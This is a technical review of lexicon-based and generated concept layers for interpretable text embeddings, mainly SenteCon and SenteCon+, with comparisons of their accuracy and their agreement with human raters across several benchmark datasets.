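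When both encoders are fine-tuned, SenteCon+ and MPNet are practically tied. On MELD emotion, the difference between 59.9% and 59.8% is about three lines of dialogue. Lin and Morency's claim of no loss in accuracy rests on this comparison. Their conclusion limits the claim to fine-tuned encoders, but their abstract omits this condition. The MELD results can't rule out a loss of 1 or 2 points, but on IMDb, which has 15,000 test reviews, a loss of more than about 0.6 points is unlikely.

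Plain SenteCon is a partial exception. Even with a fine-tuned encoder, it scores 57.2% on MELD emotion with LIWC and 56.3% with Empath, compared with 59.8% for MPNet. The loss with Empath is convincing, but the loss with LIWC is borderline. On the other classification tasks, it stays within half a point of MPNet.

Fine-tuning arranges the embeddings around the task's labels, so a linear head can recover those labels through almost any set of categories. The near-tie is therefore not evidence that LIWC's categories capture what matters in the text. The fine-tuned scores also agree much less with readers' judgments. For applications where this agreement matters, such as healthcare and psychology, Lin and Morency suggest SenteCon+ with a pre-trained encoder.

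Someone who follows this advice has to compare the pre-trained concept layer with the best black-box model they could have used instead. If they could have fine-tuned MPNet, choosing the pre-trained layer lowers accuracy by 5.2 to 8.8 points on the classification tasks. On IMDb, the error rate nearly triples, from 4.9% to 13.7%. On MOSI, R² falls from 0.694 to 0.487. Lin and Morency report pre-trained and fine-tuned results in separate tables and do not make this comparison.

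Part of this loss comes from adding the concept layer and part from not fine-tuning, in proportions that vary by task. On MELD emotion, the layer accounts for 4.3 of the 5.2 points. On IMDb, it accounts for 2.9 of the 8.8 points, and the other 5.9 come from using pre-trained rather than fine-tuned MPNet. On MOSI, the whole loss comes from not fine-tuning. Better categories could therefore help considerably on MELD emotion, but on IMDb even a layer that kept everything a linear head can use in the pre-trained embedding would still score 5.9 points below fine-tuned MPNet.

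Comparing two pre-trained models makes sense for a user who has to keep the encoder fixed, such as an organization that has stored embeddings of its documents and uses them to predict many outcomes. Saving computation is a weaker reason to keep it fixed at this scale, since Lin and Morency estimate that all their experiments, including the fine-tuning, took about 20 hours on consumer graphics cards.

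### Other encoders

Lin and Morency also tried plain SenteCon with LIWC on four other pre-trained encoders. Each cell below shows the figure for the concept layer, followed by the figure for a linear head on the full embedding.

| Encoder (parameters) | MELD emotion | MELD sentiment | SST | IMDb | MOSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet (109 million) | 47.7 / 58.9 | 57.6 / 65.0 | 86.5 / 89.5 | 84.2 / 89.2 | 0.505 / 0.482 |
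| MiniLM (23 million) | 50.7 / 59.9 | 56.4 / 64.7 | 77.9 / 81.3 | 75.7 / 81.1 | 0.411 / 0.150 |
| DistilRoBERTa (82 million) | 48.6 / 58.5 | 54.7 / 64.9 | 85.2 / 88.3 | 82.4 / 87.6 | 0.289 / 0.264 |
| BERT (109 million) | 58.7 / 56.8 | 65.4 / 63.2 | 81.3 / 86.1 | 84.4 / 89.1 | 0.364 / 0.259 |
| RoBERTa (125 million) | 56.5 / 60.5 | 60.7 / 65.0 | 79.4 / 90.3 | 83.7 / 92.0 | 0.118 / 0.177 |

No encoder beats MPNet on every dataset. On SST and MOSI, every alternative gives a less accurate concept layer, and on IMDb only BERT gives a more accurate one, by 0.2 points. On MELD emotion, however, MPNet's layer is the least accurate of the five, and switching to BERT raises accuracy from 47.7% to 58.7%. BERT's layer is also more accurate than BERT's own embedding on both MELD tasks, but only by about 2 points, which could be chance.

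In Lin and Morency's results, BERT is the best encoder for SenteCon on both MELD tasks, sentiment and emotion, while RoBERTa comes fourth on SST and last on MOSI. Their summary, however, names MPNet and RoBERTa as the best encoders on every task except MELD sentiment, where it names BERT.

A better embedding therefore does not guarantee a better concept layer. RoBERTa has the most accurate embedding on SST and IMDb, but it loses the most accuracy when the layer is added, 10.9 points on SST and 8.3 on IMDb. Differences in how the encoders were trained may be one reason. In their later work on causal effects, Lin and colleagues mention that their version of MPNet had extra training for sentence-level tasks, unlike their BERT and RoBERTa. SenteCon relies on cosine similarities between whole texts and centroids, and this kind of training is meant to make such similarities meaningful. But training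 cannot fully explain the results, because BERT's layer does well on MELD.

With MPNet, SenteCon+ improved on plain SenteCon by 6.9 points on MELD emotion, and BERT improved on MPNet by 11 points, but Lin and Morency give no result for SenteCon+ with BERT. The 4.3-point loss for pre-trained SenteCon+ on this task may therefore partly reflect the choice of encoder.

### More centroids and other reference corpora

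In tests with LIWC and the fine-tuned MPNet, extra centroids brought no substantial gain. On SST, accuracy stayed between 92.8% and 93.5%. On MELD emotion, SenteCon+ fell steadily from 59.9% with one centroid to 55.3% with four, and plain SenteCon fell from 57.2% to 55.5%. The largest improvement was on MOSI, where plain SenteCon's R² rose from 0.672 to 0.693 with three centroids, a difference no larger than the standard error.

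This test had little room to show a gain in accuracy because it used only the fine-tuned encoder, with which the single-centroid version of SenteCon+ already matched the black box. Extra centroids might help more with a pre-trained encoder, where the layer loses accuracy, but Lin and Morency report no such test.

They tested reference corpora on MELD with a pre-trained MiniLM. Without a corpus, accuracy was 50.7% on emotion and 56.4% on sentiment. The 1,109 lines from MELD raised it to 55.5% and 61.3%. The three outside corpora lowered it, although they were more than ten times as large:

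| Reference corpus | MELD emotion | MELD sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 56.4 |
| MELD | 55.5 | 61.3 |
| Telephone conversations | 49.7 | 55.6 |
| *New York Times* summaries | 49.9 | 53.9 |
| Medical abstracts | 50.6 | 55.7 |

The gain of nearly 5 points from MELD's own lines is well beyond sampling error. The harm from the other corpora is less certain, since most of those differences are 1 point or less. The corpora more similar to sitcom dialogue did not do consistently better. Lin and Morency chose telephone conversations as the closest match and medical abstracts as the most distant, but the two performed about equally well.

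Centroids made from MELD's own lines share the length and style of the lines to be scored. This alone could make the similarities more informative, so the advantage of these centroids may have little to do with how the characters in *Friends* use LIWC's words. The test covers one dataset and one small encoder, which is not enough to separate the two explanations.

### Newer encoders and old benchmarks

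These results are from 2023, on datasets published between 2011 and 2019, and newer systems have since done much better on some of them. *CLEAR* reports 70.4% accuracy on MELD emotion, compared with 59.8% for the fine-tuned MPNet, although the newer system also uses sound, video and the surrounding conversation. On MOSI, *Beyond Generative Decoding* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.883 between predictions and ratings for a recent language model that received only the text. R² cannot exceed the square of the correlation, so the model's R² is at most 0.78, compared with 0.694 for the fine-tuned MPNet. The two models may have been tested on different clips.

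The choice of benchmarks also limits how far the results apply. Four of the five tasks concern sentiment, which is close to the categories for positive and negative emotion in LIWC and Empath. The pre-trained layers lost more accuracy when the task was to identify particular emotions. They could lose even more on outcomes that resemble no category, such as whether a hotel review is genuine, but these experiments include no such task.

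No one appears to have published a repeat of the accuracy tests with a newer encoder. Lin and colleagues used SenteCon again in 2024, but with BERT, RoBERTa, MPNet and MiniLM, all from the same generation. Their study of weight-loss drugs found similar errors in predicting weight loss for every representation, from word counts to full embeddings. They suggest that strong regularization, which limits how well a model can fit fine detail, may have cancelled the advantage of the richer representations, so the result does not necessarily mean that SenteCon keeps all the useful information.

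In *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, Moghadasi (2026) trained linear classifiers on the embeddings of eleven pre-trained encoders, without a lexicon, using 4,000 sentences from SST-2. Accuracy ranged from 77.4% for a 2021 version of MiniLM to 91.3% for Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a 2025 model with 4 billion parameters. The best result is about 2 points below the fine-tuned MPNet's 93.4% on SST, although the training and test sentences differ. Repeating the comparison with a newer encoder would probably narrow the gap between pre-trained and fine-tuned models on this task, but might not close it.

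Moghadasi also found that, in all eleven encoders, two sentences with the same sentiment were hardly more similar than two with opposite sentiments. The average difference in cosine similarity was between 0.003 and 0.064, and the newest and largest models did no better. Topic and other properties account for most of the similarity. SenteCon's scores are cosine similarities, so favourable and unfavourable reviews may get nearly the same score on "positive emotion". A linear head can still pick up small differences by giving them large weights, as SenteCon's 88.0% on SST shows. However, a stronger encoder could improve the embedding's accuracy without making the category scores much more distinct.

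Uddin and colleagues more recently measured how much accuracy is lost by not fine-tuning. With 8,192 labelled texts, a linear classifier on the last layer of pre-trained RoBERTa-large scored 87.9% on SST-2 and 91.1% on IMDb. Fine-tuning raised these scores to 94.2% and 94.3%. Across eleven datasets, the average gap was 3.3 points with 8,192 labels, 6.0 points with 512 and 10.5 points with 64. This is contrary to the common expectation that small datasets favour a fixed encoder, although every method also had a separate labelled set, usually of 1,024 texts, for choosing its settings.

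The same experiments suggest that much of the gap comes from how the classifier uses the encoder. Uddin and colleagues built another classifier that left every weight in RoBERTa-large unchanged. It placed each text in several short prompts, such as one ending "It was" and a blank, and combined information from twelve layers of the network. It scored 95.1% on SST-2 and 94.5% on IMDb, slightly above fine-tuning. On six datasets not used in its design, it scored half a point higher than fine-tuning with 512 labels and 0.4 points lower with 8,192.

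A pre-trained encoder can therefore contain much more usable information about sentiment than a linear head extracts from a single embedding, which is what SenteCon starts from. A lexicon-based layer that used several encoder layers or prompts might recover some of the lost accuracy without fine-tuning, but nobody appears to have tested this.

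## Accuracy of concept layers built without word lists

With a pre-trained encoder, SenteCon+ was less accurate on all four classification tasks than the embedding it was built on. The word lists may be the cause, since researchers wrote them for other purposes and they can miss what a task needs. But any layer of named concepts might lose accuracy, because the linear head no longer receives the whole embedding. A direct test would compare a lexicon with a set of task-specific concepts on the same encoder and texts, but nobody appears to have published one.

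Methods without a word list offer indirect evidence about the accuracy cost of lexicon-based ones. They usually lose accuracy too, but as with SenteCon, the loss becomes small or disappears when the task's labels help shape the concept scores.

### Concepts proposed by a language model

In *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to generate the concepts. Their Text Bottleneck Model starts with no concepts and adds them in rounds. Each round selects training texts that have the same concept scores but large prediction errors, and GPT-4 proposes a concept that would distinguish them. For example, if the only concepts so far are food quality and atmosphere, a three-star and a five-star review that praise both get the same scores. Adding "menu variety" separates them if the three-star review complains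 about limited choices. The model keeps a new concept only if it improves predictions on a sample of the training texts. The process stops after 30 rounds, so the model has at most 30 concepts.

GPT-4 scores a text by answering one question per concept. A positive answer scores +1 and a negative answer scores −1. The score is 0 if the text is unclear or doesn't mention the subject. A linear head then predicts the outcome from these scores alone.

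Ludan and colleagues tried this on twelve datasets, mostly with 250 texts for training and 250 for testing. Three of the datasets ask for a numerical rating. Average accuracy on the other nine, in percent, was as follows:

| Model | Three sentiment tasks | Six other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Text Bottleneck Model | 89.6 | 74.5 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 90.0 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4, shown up to ten examples | 84.0 | 76.5 |
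| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 82.5 | 71.8 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 79.1 | 67.1 |

The lead over BERT and DeBERTa is weak evidence of how much accuracy the layer loses, because GPT-4 does the scoring and is far more capable than either model. GPT-4 itself is a more natural baseline, but the comparison is still uneven because the linear head was trained on 250 labelled texts and GPT-4 was given at most ten. GPT-4's low average on sentiment comes almost entirely from a poetry dataset. The test sets are also so small that each accuracy has a standard error of 2 to 3 points.

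The layer's largest losses are too big to be due to chance. It scored 19.5 points below fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on fake news and 14 points below it on classifying patents. Ludan and colleagues suggest that some tasks don't break down into concepts whose effects add up. For instance, whether a claim is accurate may depend on when someone made it, and a linear head can't represent that. GPT-4 also scored the fake-news concepts badly. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.31 with people's, compared with 0.76 for restaurant reviews. One concept was whether the claims would survive fact-checking, which GPT-4 judged without any outside source.

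Every new text needs a separate GPT-4 call for each concept. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) avoided these calls in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. They asked ChatGPT to list concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for unfavourable reviews. The encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 embeds each concept and each text, and the dot product of the two embeddings is the concept score. This step is much like SenteCon, except that SenteCon uses the centroid of a word list instead of a short phrase. They then trained a second encoder, RoBERTa-base, to reproduce the scores, and put a linear head on top.

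Before that training, they applied what they call automatic concept correction. For a training text of class *y*,

corrected score = the original score, if it is positive and the concept comes from the list for class *y*; otherwise 0

The table gives accuracy in percent with and without this step. AG News contains short news items on four topics, and DBpedia contains encyclopedia entries in 14 classes.

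| Dataset | Concepts | Uncorrected | Corrected | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 208 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 94.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 248 | 93.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
| AG News | 216 | 90.1 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| DBpedia | 476 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

In the uncorrected version, RoBERTa only learns to reproduce similarities from a pre-trained encoder, and the class labels are used only to train the linear head. This version scores 4.5 to 5 points lower than fine-tuned RoBERTa on three of the four datasets. Pre-trained SenteCon+ scores lower than fine-tuned MPNet by a similar margin on SST, but the encoders and training sets differ too much to rank the two methods.

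The correction removes nearly all of the gap, but it builds the review's label into the training targets. For a favourable review, the target for every concept on the unfavourable list is zero, including "overpriced", even if the reviewer complains about the bill. The "overpriced" score therefore partly reflects whether the review is unfavourable, which is a form of information leakage. As with fine-tuned SenteCon, the near-tie is weak evidence about the concepts themselves.

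MPNet took about 1.7 hours to label DBpedia's 560,000 training texts with similarity scores, while the language model Llama 3 8B took 8.8 hours to label 1,000 of them. Llama's labels gave higher accuracy than uncorrected similarity scores on three of the four datasets when RoBERTa was the encoder, but lower accuracy on all four when GPT-2 was. After training, scoring a new text takes one pass through the encoder.

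### Concepts that get their names after training

In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) let the model learn its own concepts and name them afterwards. They attach a small module to each of the 12 layers of RoBERTa-base. The module turns the vector of every word or word fragment into 56 numbers and multiplies each by a gate between 0 and 1, which can suppress a concept for one word and keep it for another. A weighted average over the text then gives 56 concept scores per layer, or 672 in all. The weight the final predictor gives each layer varies from text to text, so it isn't quite a linear head.

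The modules learn from the task's labels, without concept labels, and from penalties that push the model to use few concepts per text and avoid duplicate concepts. After training, two language models propose a name for each concept from the phrases that activate it most, and a third picks one. Ranjbar and colleagues warn that some of the names are broad or misleading.

They compared several versions with fine-tuned RoBERTa on AG News and on GoEmotions, a dataset of short comments with 28 emotion labels. The GoEmotions scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the emotions and counts each equally, however rare. F1 balances the share of a model's labels that are right against the share of true labels it finds. Both columns use a scale of 0 to 100.

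| Model | AG News accuracy | GoEmotions macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, no concept layer | 94.8 | 52.3 |
| Concept modules trained together with the encoder | 94.4 | 45.9 |
| The same, without the concept penalties | 94.1 | 45.1 |
| Concept modules on an encoder fine-tuned first, then frozen | 95.1 | 50.9 |
| Concept modules on a pre-trained, frozen encoder | not tested | 38.0 |
| Concept Bottleneck LLM | 94.5 | not tested |
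| HI-Concept | 94.7 | not tested |

HI-Concept is an earlier method that searches for concepts with a large effect on the prediction. On AG News, all the methods fall within about 1 point of each other. With 7,600 test items, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.25 points. The baseline also differs by 0.3 points between papers, at 94.8% here and 95.1% in the study by Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues. AG News is too easy to show which way of building concepts loses the least accuracy, but the results do show that a layer with no word list can match a fine-tuned encoder when the labels have shaped either the encoder or the concepts.

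On GoEmotions, the loss is 1.4 points when the encoder has already learned the task, 6.4 when the encoder and concepts learn together, and 14.3 when the encoder is only pre-trained. SenteCon's results also depended heavily on whether the encoder had learned the task, so this dependence isn't specific to lexicons. Some of the 14.3-point loss must come from not fine-tuning the encoder rather than from the concept modules, but Ranjbar and colleagues don't report a black-box baseline on the frozen encoder, which would separate the two effects.

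The version without penalties passes predictions through the same small modules but doesn't push them to form sparse or distinct concepts. It is no more accurate, so the penalties don't measurably reduce accuracy here. The narrow bottleneck that predictions pass through is a more likely cause of the loss, and *Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models for Text Analysis* likewise attributes part of the weakness of text bottlenecks to limits in their architecture. But the same bottleneck loses only 1.4 points on an encoder already trained on the task, so it can't be the whole explanation. Learning the task and the concepts at the same time seems to be harder than learning one after the other.

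F1 falls most for rare emotions. When the encoder and concepts are trained together, it falls by an average of 12.4 points on the eight emotions with fewer than 100 test examples, and by 2.9 points on the two with 500 or more. F1 for embarrassment drops from 49.2 to 29.0. Most of the loss on rare emotions would not show up in overall accuracy, and the same may be true for SenteCon on MELD.

In a test on toxic comments, the concept modules lowered performance less. A fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer encoder, had an F1 of 71.6 on the main toxicity label without the modules and 70.8 with them.

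Scoring all 7,600 AG News items takes 58 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Reading the scores takes longer because the activation is spread over many concepts. The ten most active concepts account for about half of the total activation in an AG News item, but only 13% in a GoEmotions comment.

### Answers to yes/no questions

An embedding made of answers to yes/no questions has a natural zero, which SenteCon's similarities lack, but it needs a good set of questions. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on brain scans of three people who each listened to more than 20 hours of stories. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions, such as "Does the sentence describe a physical action?", and two open language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters answered them for the ten most recent words. A linear model then predicted activity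 across the brain from the answers.

This method, QA-Emb, made predictions that had an average correlation of 0.116 with the measured activity. Benara and colleagues report that this is 26% higher than the correlation for Eng1000, an interpretable baseline whose 985 features record how often words occur near particular other words. A later table in the same paper gives averages of 0.114 for QA-Emb and 0.097 for Eng1000, a difference of about 18%. QA-Emb's correlation was also 5% higher than that of BERT's embedding and 7% lower than that of the best embedding from the larger LLaMA models. BERT and LLaMA were pre-trained, and only a linear model was fitted to the scans, so these results don't show how QA-Emb compares with a fine-tuned encoder.

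Benara and colleagues also cut the list to 29 questions. For one participant, the shorter list still beat all 985 features of Eng1000, with a correlation of 0.122 against 0.118. The longer list reached 0.136 for the same participant, so shortening it lowered the correlation by about a tenth. The comparison with BERT used the longer list.

QA-Emb needs one language-model call per question for every text. To reduce the number of calls, Benara and colleagues trained a single RoBERTa model to answer all 674 questions at once. Its answers agreed with the language model's 88.5% of the time. Using its estimated probability of "yes" instead of a yes-or-no answer gave an average correlation of 0.113, almost the same as with the language model's own answers.

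*A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CQG-MBQA, a method meant to produce yes/no questions that suit any text. It groups a large corpus into clusters of similar texts, then prompts a language model for questions whose answer is "yes" within a cluster and "no" in the neighbouring ones. For a cluster about whales and dolphins, a question about echolocation is better than "Does it live in water?", because the answer to the latter is also "yes" for sharks.

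They estimated that using GPT-4o-mini to answer 10,000 such questions about 8.8 million passages would cost $244,551. They instead trained a small classifier for each question on top of a frozen encoder, which reduced the cost to $41. The classifiers reproduce 96% of the language model's answers. Like a SenteCon score, each classifier's answer is a function of the text's embedding.

Oda and colleagues extended this method by arranging the questions in four levels, from general to specific. They split a corpus of 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, split each of those into five, and repeated the five-way split twice more, generating questions for every cluster. They tested each level separately, without training on the tasks. The table gives three measures on a scale of 0 to 100: how closely similarities between embeddings match people's ratings of how similar two sentences are, how well automatic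 clusters match known topics, and how highly a search ranks the right documents.

| Embedding | Questions | Similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | at most 400 | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
| Level 2 | 861 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| Level 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| Level 4 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| CQG-MBQA, original | about 10,000 | 77.6 | 35.5 | 30.0 |
| AnglE (black box) | none | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |

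AnglE is the most informative baseline, because Oda and colleagues' classifiers start from an encoder trained with the AnglE method. Replacing the embedding with nearly 14,000 answers lowers scores by about 7 points on similarity and 4 on clustering, but 25 on retrieval. Even BM25, a decades-old word-matching formula, scores 43.2 on retrieval. A search often depends on a particular name or number, which general questions probably don't cover.

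Most of the benefit comes by level 3. Sun, Huang and colleagues likewise found that similarity scores levelled off at around 3,000 questions, about a hundred times the 29 or 30 concepts that were enough for a single outcome, where the outcome determined which concepts to keep.

3,000 answers per text are too many for a person to read. Both teams measure the reader's burden by counting the questions answered "yes" for both texts in a pair, since those account for the texts' similarity. The average in CQG-MBQA is 449. Oda and colleagues reduce this count by linking each question to a more general one at the level above and showing the reader only the general ones. The similarity score doesn't change, because it still uses the detailed answers.

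However, the shorter explanation is less exact. For many pairs of levels, a language model trained to detect whether one sentence implies another classified just over two-thirds of the specific questions as implying their general replacements. In Oda and colleagues' example, a question about whether a text concerns health or medical conditions becomes one about "physical or anatomical concepts". They checked only a sample of the questions by hand and acknowledge the need for a fuller human evaluation.

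### A published lexicon compared with generated concepts

A lexicon's main advantage is that it stays the same across studies. Two research groups that use LIWC's anger category use the same word list, and if they also use the same pre-trained encoder and plain SenteCon, they get the same centroid. They can then test whether anger predicts depression in both samples. Fine-tuning the encoder or adding a reference corpus loses part of this advantage because the centroids then differ between studies.

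The list is also available before the study begins. It requires no labelled texts and no language model to propose concepts, and scoring a text takes one pass through an encoder and a few dozen cosine similarities. Bottlenecks with concepts chosen or learned for a task need labelled examples, and several also need a large language model. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) reduce the resources needed by using a small language model to label the concepts, without human annotation.

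Generated concepts fit the task better than word-list categories. In the Yelp experiment, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues deleted the concept "overpriced" from the trained model. The predictions for 2,726 reviews changed from unfavourable to favourable, and a separate model classified 79% of those reviews as complaining of high prices. LIWC's closest category is money, which doesn't separate complaints about prices from other mentions of them.

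A drawback of fitting concepts to each dataset is that every dataset gets its own list, in its own wording. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), a study of hate speech, notes that generated concepts are usually short free-text descriptions with no standard format, and uses plain adjectives instead. Generated lists also lack LIWC's human checks, so flawed concepts get through. Ludan and colleagues reviewed their own concepts on six datasets and found that 25% duplicated another concept and 15% gave away the task's label.

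A general-purpose question set could combine some of these strengths. Oda and colleagues' questions need no task labels and, once published, could stay the same across studies, as LIWC's categories do. The second level of their question set would give researchers 861 fixed dimensions, more than sixteen times as many as SenteCon takes from LIWC.

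## Whether the category scores match what readers see in the text

Lin and Morency compared SenteCon's scores with the judgements of people who read the same texts. Scores from a pre-trained encoder agreed with readers more closely than word counts did, while scores from a fine-tuned encoder agreed less closely. This is the main argument against fine-tuning the encoder.

### How readers rated the lines

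Lin and Morency drew 100 lines at random from MELD, the dataset of dialogue from *Friends*. They recruited fluent English speakers through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and had six people rate each line on each of SenteCon's 52 LIWC categories, for a total of 31,200 ratings.

To avoid tiring the raters, they split the categories at random into five sets of 8 to 11. A rater saw one line at a time, next to one set of categories, and judged how far the line's language, content and meaning expressed each of them. The scale had three points:

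| Rating | Definition |
|---|---|
| 0 | The rater can't imagine any scenario in which the speaker was expressing the topic |
| 1 | The rater can imagine at least one such scenario |
| 2 | The most natural interpretation of the line clearly expresses the topic |

These definitions measure how easily a topic can be read into a line, not how strongly the line expresses it. "I'm furious" and "I'm a bit annoyed" would both get a 2 for anger. The middle rating is also easy to give to a short line, since someone who says "What?" could be expressing almost anything.

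The raters agreed moderately well. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the things rated rather than disagreement among raters. It averaged 0.686, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.606 to 0.746. By a common guideline, agreement is moderate from 0.5 and good from 0.75. The lowest ICC, 0.580, was for a set that mixed clear topics such as family and religion with netspeak, nonfluencies and causation, which are hard to think of as topics.

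Because raters disagree, the highest correlation any score can be expected to reach with their average rating is roughly the square root of that average's reliability. If 0.686 is the reliability of the six-person average, the limit is about 0.83. If it is the reliability of one rater, the limit is about 0.96, because averaging six raters increases reliability. Lin and Morency don't specify which, but both limits are well above the correlations in the examples they print.

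### Agreement before and after fine-tuning

Each line has 52 average ratings from readers, *a*₁ to *a*₅₂, and 52 scores from a given method, *h*₁ to *h*₅₂. The agreement between them is the Pearson correlation

*r* = Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*h*ᵢ − *h̄*) / √(Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² × Σ(*h*ᵢ − *h̄*)²)

where *ā* and *h̄* are the line's average rating and average score, and the sums run over the 52 categories. The result is 1 if the scores rise exactly in step with the ratings and negative if the line's highest scores tend to fall on categories that readers rated low. Lin and Morency averaged *r* over the lines and used paired t-tests, which compare two methods line by line.

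With a pre-trained MPNet, the scores from SenteCon and SenteCon+ matched readers' judgments much more closely than those from LIWC counts or soft matching. With an MPNet fine-tuned on MELD, they matched much less closely than those from the word-based methods. Both differences were statistically significant. Fine-tuning raised SenteCon's accuracy on MELD emotion from 47.7% to 57.2% but made its scores match readers' judgments less closely.

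Adding a reference corpus, as SenteCon+ does, did not have this effect. With the same encoder, SenteCon and SenteCon+ did not differ significantly in agreement with readers, so Lin and Morency recommend pre-trained SenteCon+ where agreement matters.

They also report correlations for ten randomly chosen lines. Two have identical figures for both fine-tuned versions, which looks like a copying error, so the table below omits them. It also shortens some lines.

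| Line | SenteCon, pre-trained | SenteCon, fine-tuned | SenteCon+, pre-trained | SenteCon+, fine-tuned | LIWC counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What?" | −0.054 | 0.223 | 0.251 | −0.129 | 0.112 |
| "Really?" | 0.175 | 0.147 | −0.011 | 0.089 | 0.211 |
| "This is totally your fault!" | 0.663 | 0.465 | 0.672 | 0.409 | 0.453 |
| "My first time with Carol was" | 0.456 | −0.041 | 0.487 | 0.126 | 0.166 |
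| "You can have this back when…" | 0.192 | −0.163 | 0.138 | −0.176 | −0.064 |
| "…I think maybe I should talk first." | 0.311 | −0.026 | 0.381 | 0.126 | 0.245 |
| "Hey. Call me when you get there." | 0.158 | −0.049 | 0.365 | 0.314 | 0.143 |
| "What?! I didn't touch a guitar!" | 0.646 | 0.284 | 0.529 | 0.320 | 0.407 |
| Average of the eight | 0.318 | 0.105 | 0.352 | 0.135 | 0.209 |

The averages are in the same order as in the full study. Even the highest agreement seems modest, because a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in a line's ratings.

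The drop is clearest for "My first time with Carol was", which a reader may well infer is about sex, although none of its words is sexual on its own. Plain SenteCon's correlation on this line fell from 0.456 with a pre-trained encoder to −0.041 after fine-tuning. The correlation for word counts was 0.166. "This is totally your fault!" held up better, perhaps because an accusation is close to the emotions that the encoder learned to classify.

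Most of the smaller differences could be noise. A correlation across 52 categories has a standard error of about 0.14 when the true value is near zero, and probably more here because many LIWC categories overlap. The rise from −0.054 to 0.223 on "What?" is therefore not good evidence that fine-tuning helps with short questions.

### Comparing categories within a line

The correlation compares the scores of different categories within a single line. A linear head's predictions change only when a category's score changes from one line to the next, so a layer can have a low correlation and still capture the differences between lines well.

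Suppose readers rate a line 2 for anger, 1 for work and 0 for religion, and the layer scores it 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The correlation between the ratings and the scores is 1. If fine-tuning then adds 0.3 to every line's religion score, this line's scores become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, and the correlation falls to −0.5. But the shift doesn't change how lines rank on religion, and the head can cancel it by adjusting its constant.

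Some of the drop after fine-tuning could come from shifts like this one rather than from a change in what the categories measure. Standardizing each category's scores over many lines before computing the correlations would remove such shifts, but Lin and Morency don't report a standardized version.

The same feature of the measure can also make a layer look better than it is. In sitcom dialogue, readers probably find social processes and present focus in most lines, and religion and death in few. A layer that gave every line the same scores, high on the first two and low on the others, would correlate positively with the ratings even though its scores did not depend on the text. A useful baseline would give every line the average rating for each category. The study has no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of the pre-trained layer's agreement with readers depends on the text of each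 line.

Lin and Morency have published the ratings, so other researchers could compute the baseline. They could also correlate scores with ratings separately for each category, to check, for example, whether readers saw the most anger in the lines with the highest anger scores. The 100 lines may contain too few examples of rare topics such as death.

### Short lines from one sitcom

All the ratings come from MELD, whose lines are unusually short. Poria, Hazarika and colleagues (2018) report in *MELD* that about 42% of the lines have fewer than five words, so a random sample of 100 probably contains around 40 of them. A three-word line can match only a few LIWC categories, so most of its counts are zero, whereas SenteCon gives it a graded score on all 52. With longer texts, more categories would have nonzero counts, and the gap in agreement might be smaller.

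Film reviews, interviews and essays are all much longer than a line of dialogue. *EmotionLines* (2018), the dataset from which MELD grew, reports an average of 10.67 words for *Friends* lines and 6.84 for private chat messages, so private chat would be an even harder case. The raters in Lin and Morency's study did not rate any clinical texts or any of Empath's categories.

The raters also saw each line without the rest of the scene, whereas the three annotators who assigned MELD's emotion labels watched the video clips. In an example from Poria and colleagues, the words "Great, now he is waving back" suggest joy, but annotators chose "disgust" because of the speaker's flat tone and frown. They labeled "This guy fell asleep!" as "anger" only after seeing the actor's face and hearing the pitch of his voice.

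An encoder fine-tuned on MELD therefore learns to predict how viewers judged the clips, while the raters judged the words alone. This difference could explain part of the drop in agreement, but probably not all of it, since tone of voice matters little for judging whether a line is about money, home or the body.

### Word sense

Lin and Morency attribute the better agreement of the pre-trained version to context, citing their test of five ambiguous words against synonyms for each meaning. The words came from online lists of homonyms. A word qualified if MELD or SST had at least ten sentences containing it, with at least five for each meaning. The synonyms were a random choice from the *Oxford English Dictionary*. The full results, from the clearest separation to the weakest, were as follows:

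| Word and its two meanings | Ratio | Similarity to the correct meaning | Similarity to the other meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| cool (calm or impressive) | 1.43 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| dark (dim or sinister) | 1.26 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| hard (forceful or difficult) | 1.26 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| dull (boring or unintelligent) | 1.16 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| bright (shining or intelligent) | 1.14 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The ratio is the first similarity divided by the second, so a value above 1 means that similarity to the correct meaning is higher. The difference in similarity is statistically significant for each word. This improves on word counting, which would give "bright" the same categories in every sentence.

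The ratio is an average, however, so it does not show how often the scores point to the wrong meaning. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019), which introduced the measure, reports an average ratio of 1.43 for BERT's own embeddings, with 2.43% of the words closer to the wrong sense. The two sets of ratios are not directly comparable, because the BERT experiment used the average embedding of many uses of a word in one sense instead of three synonyms.

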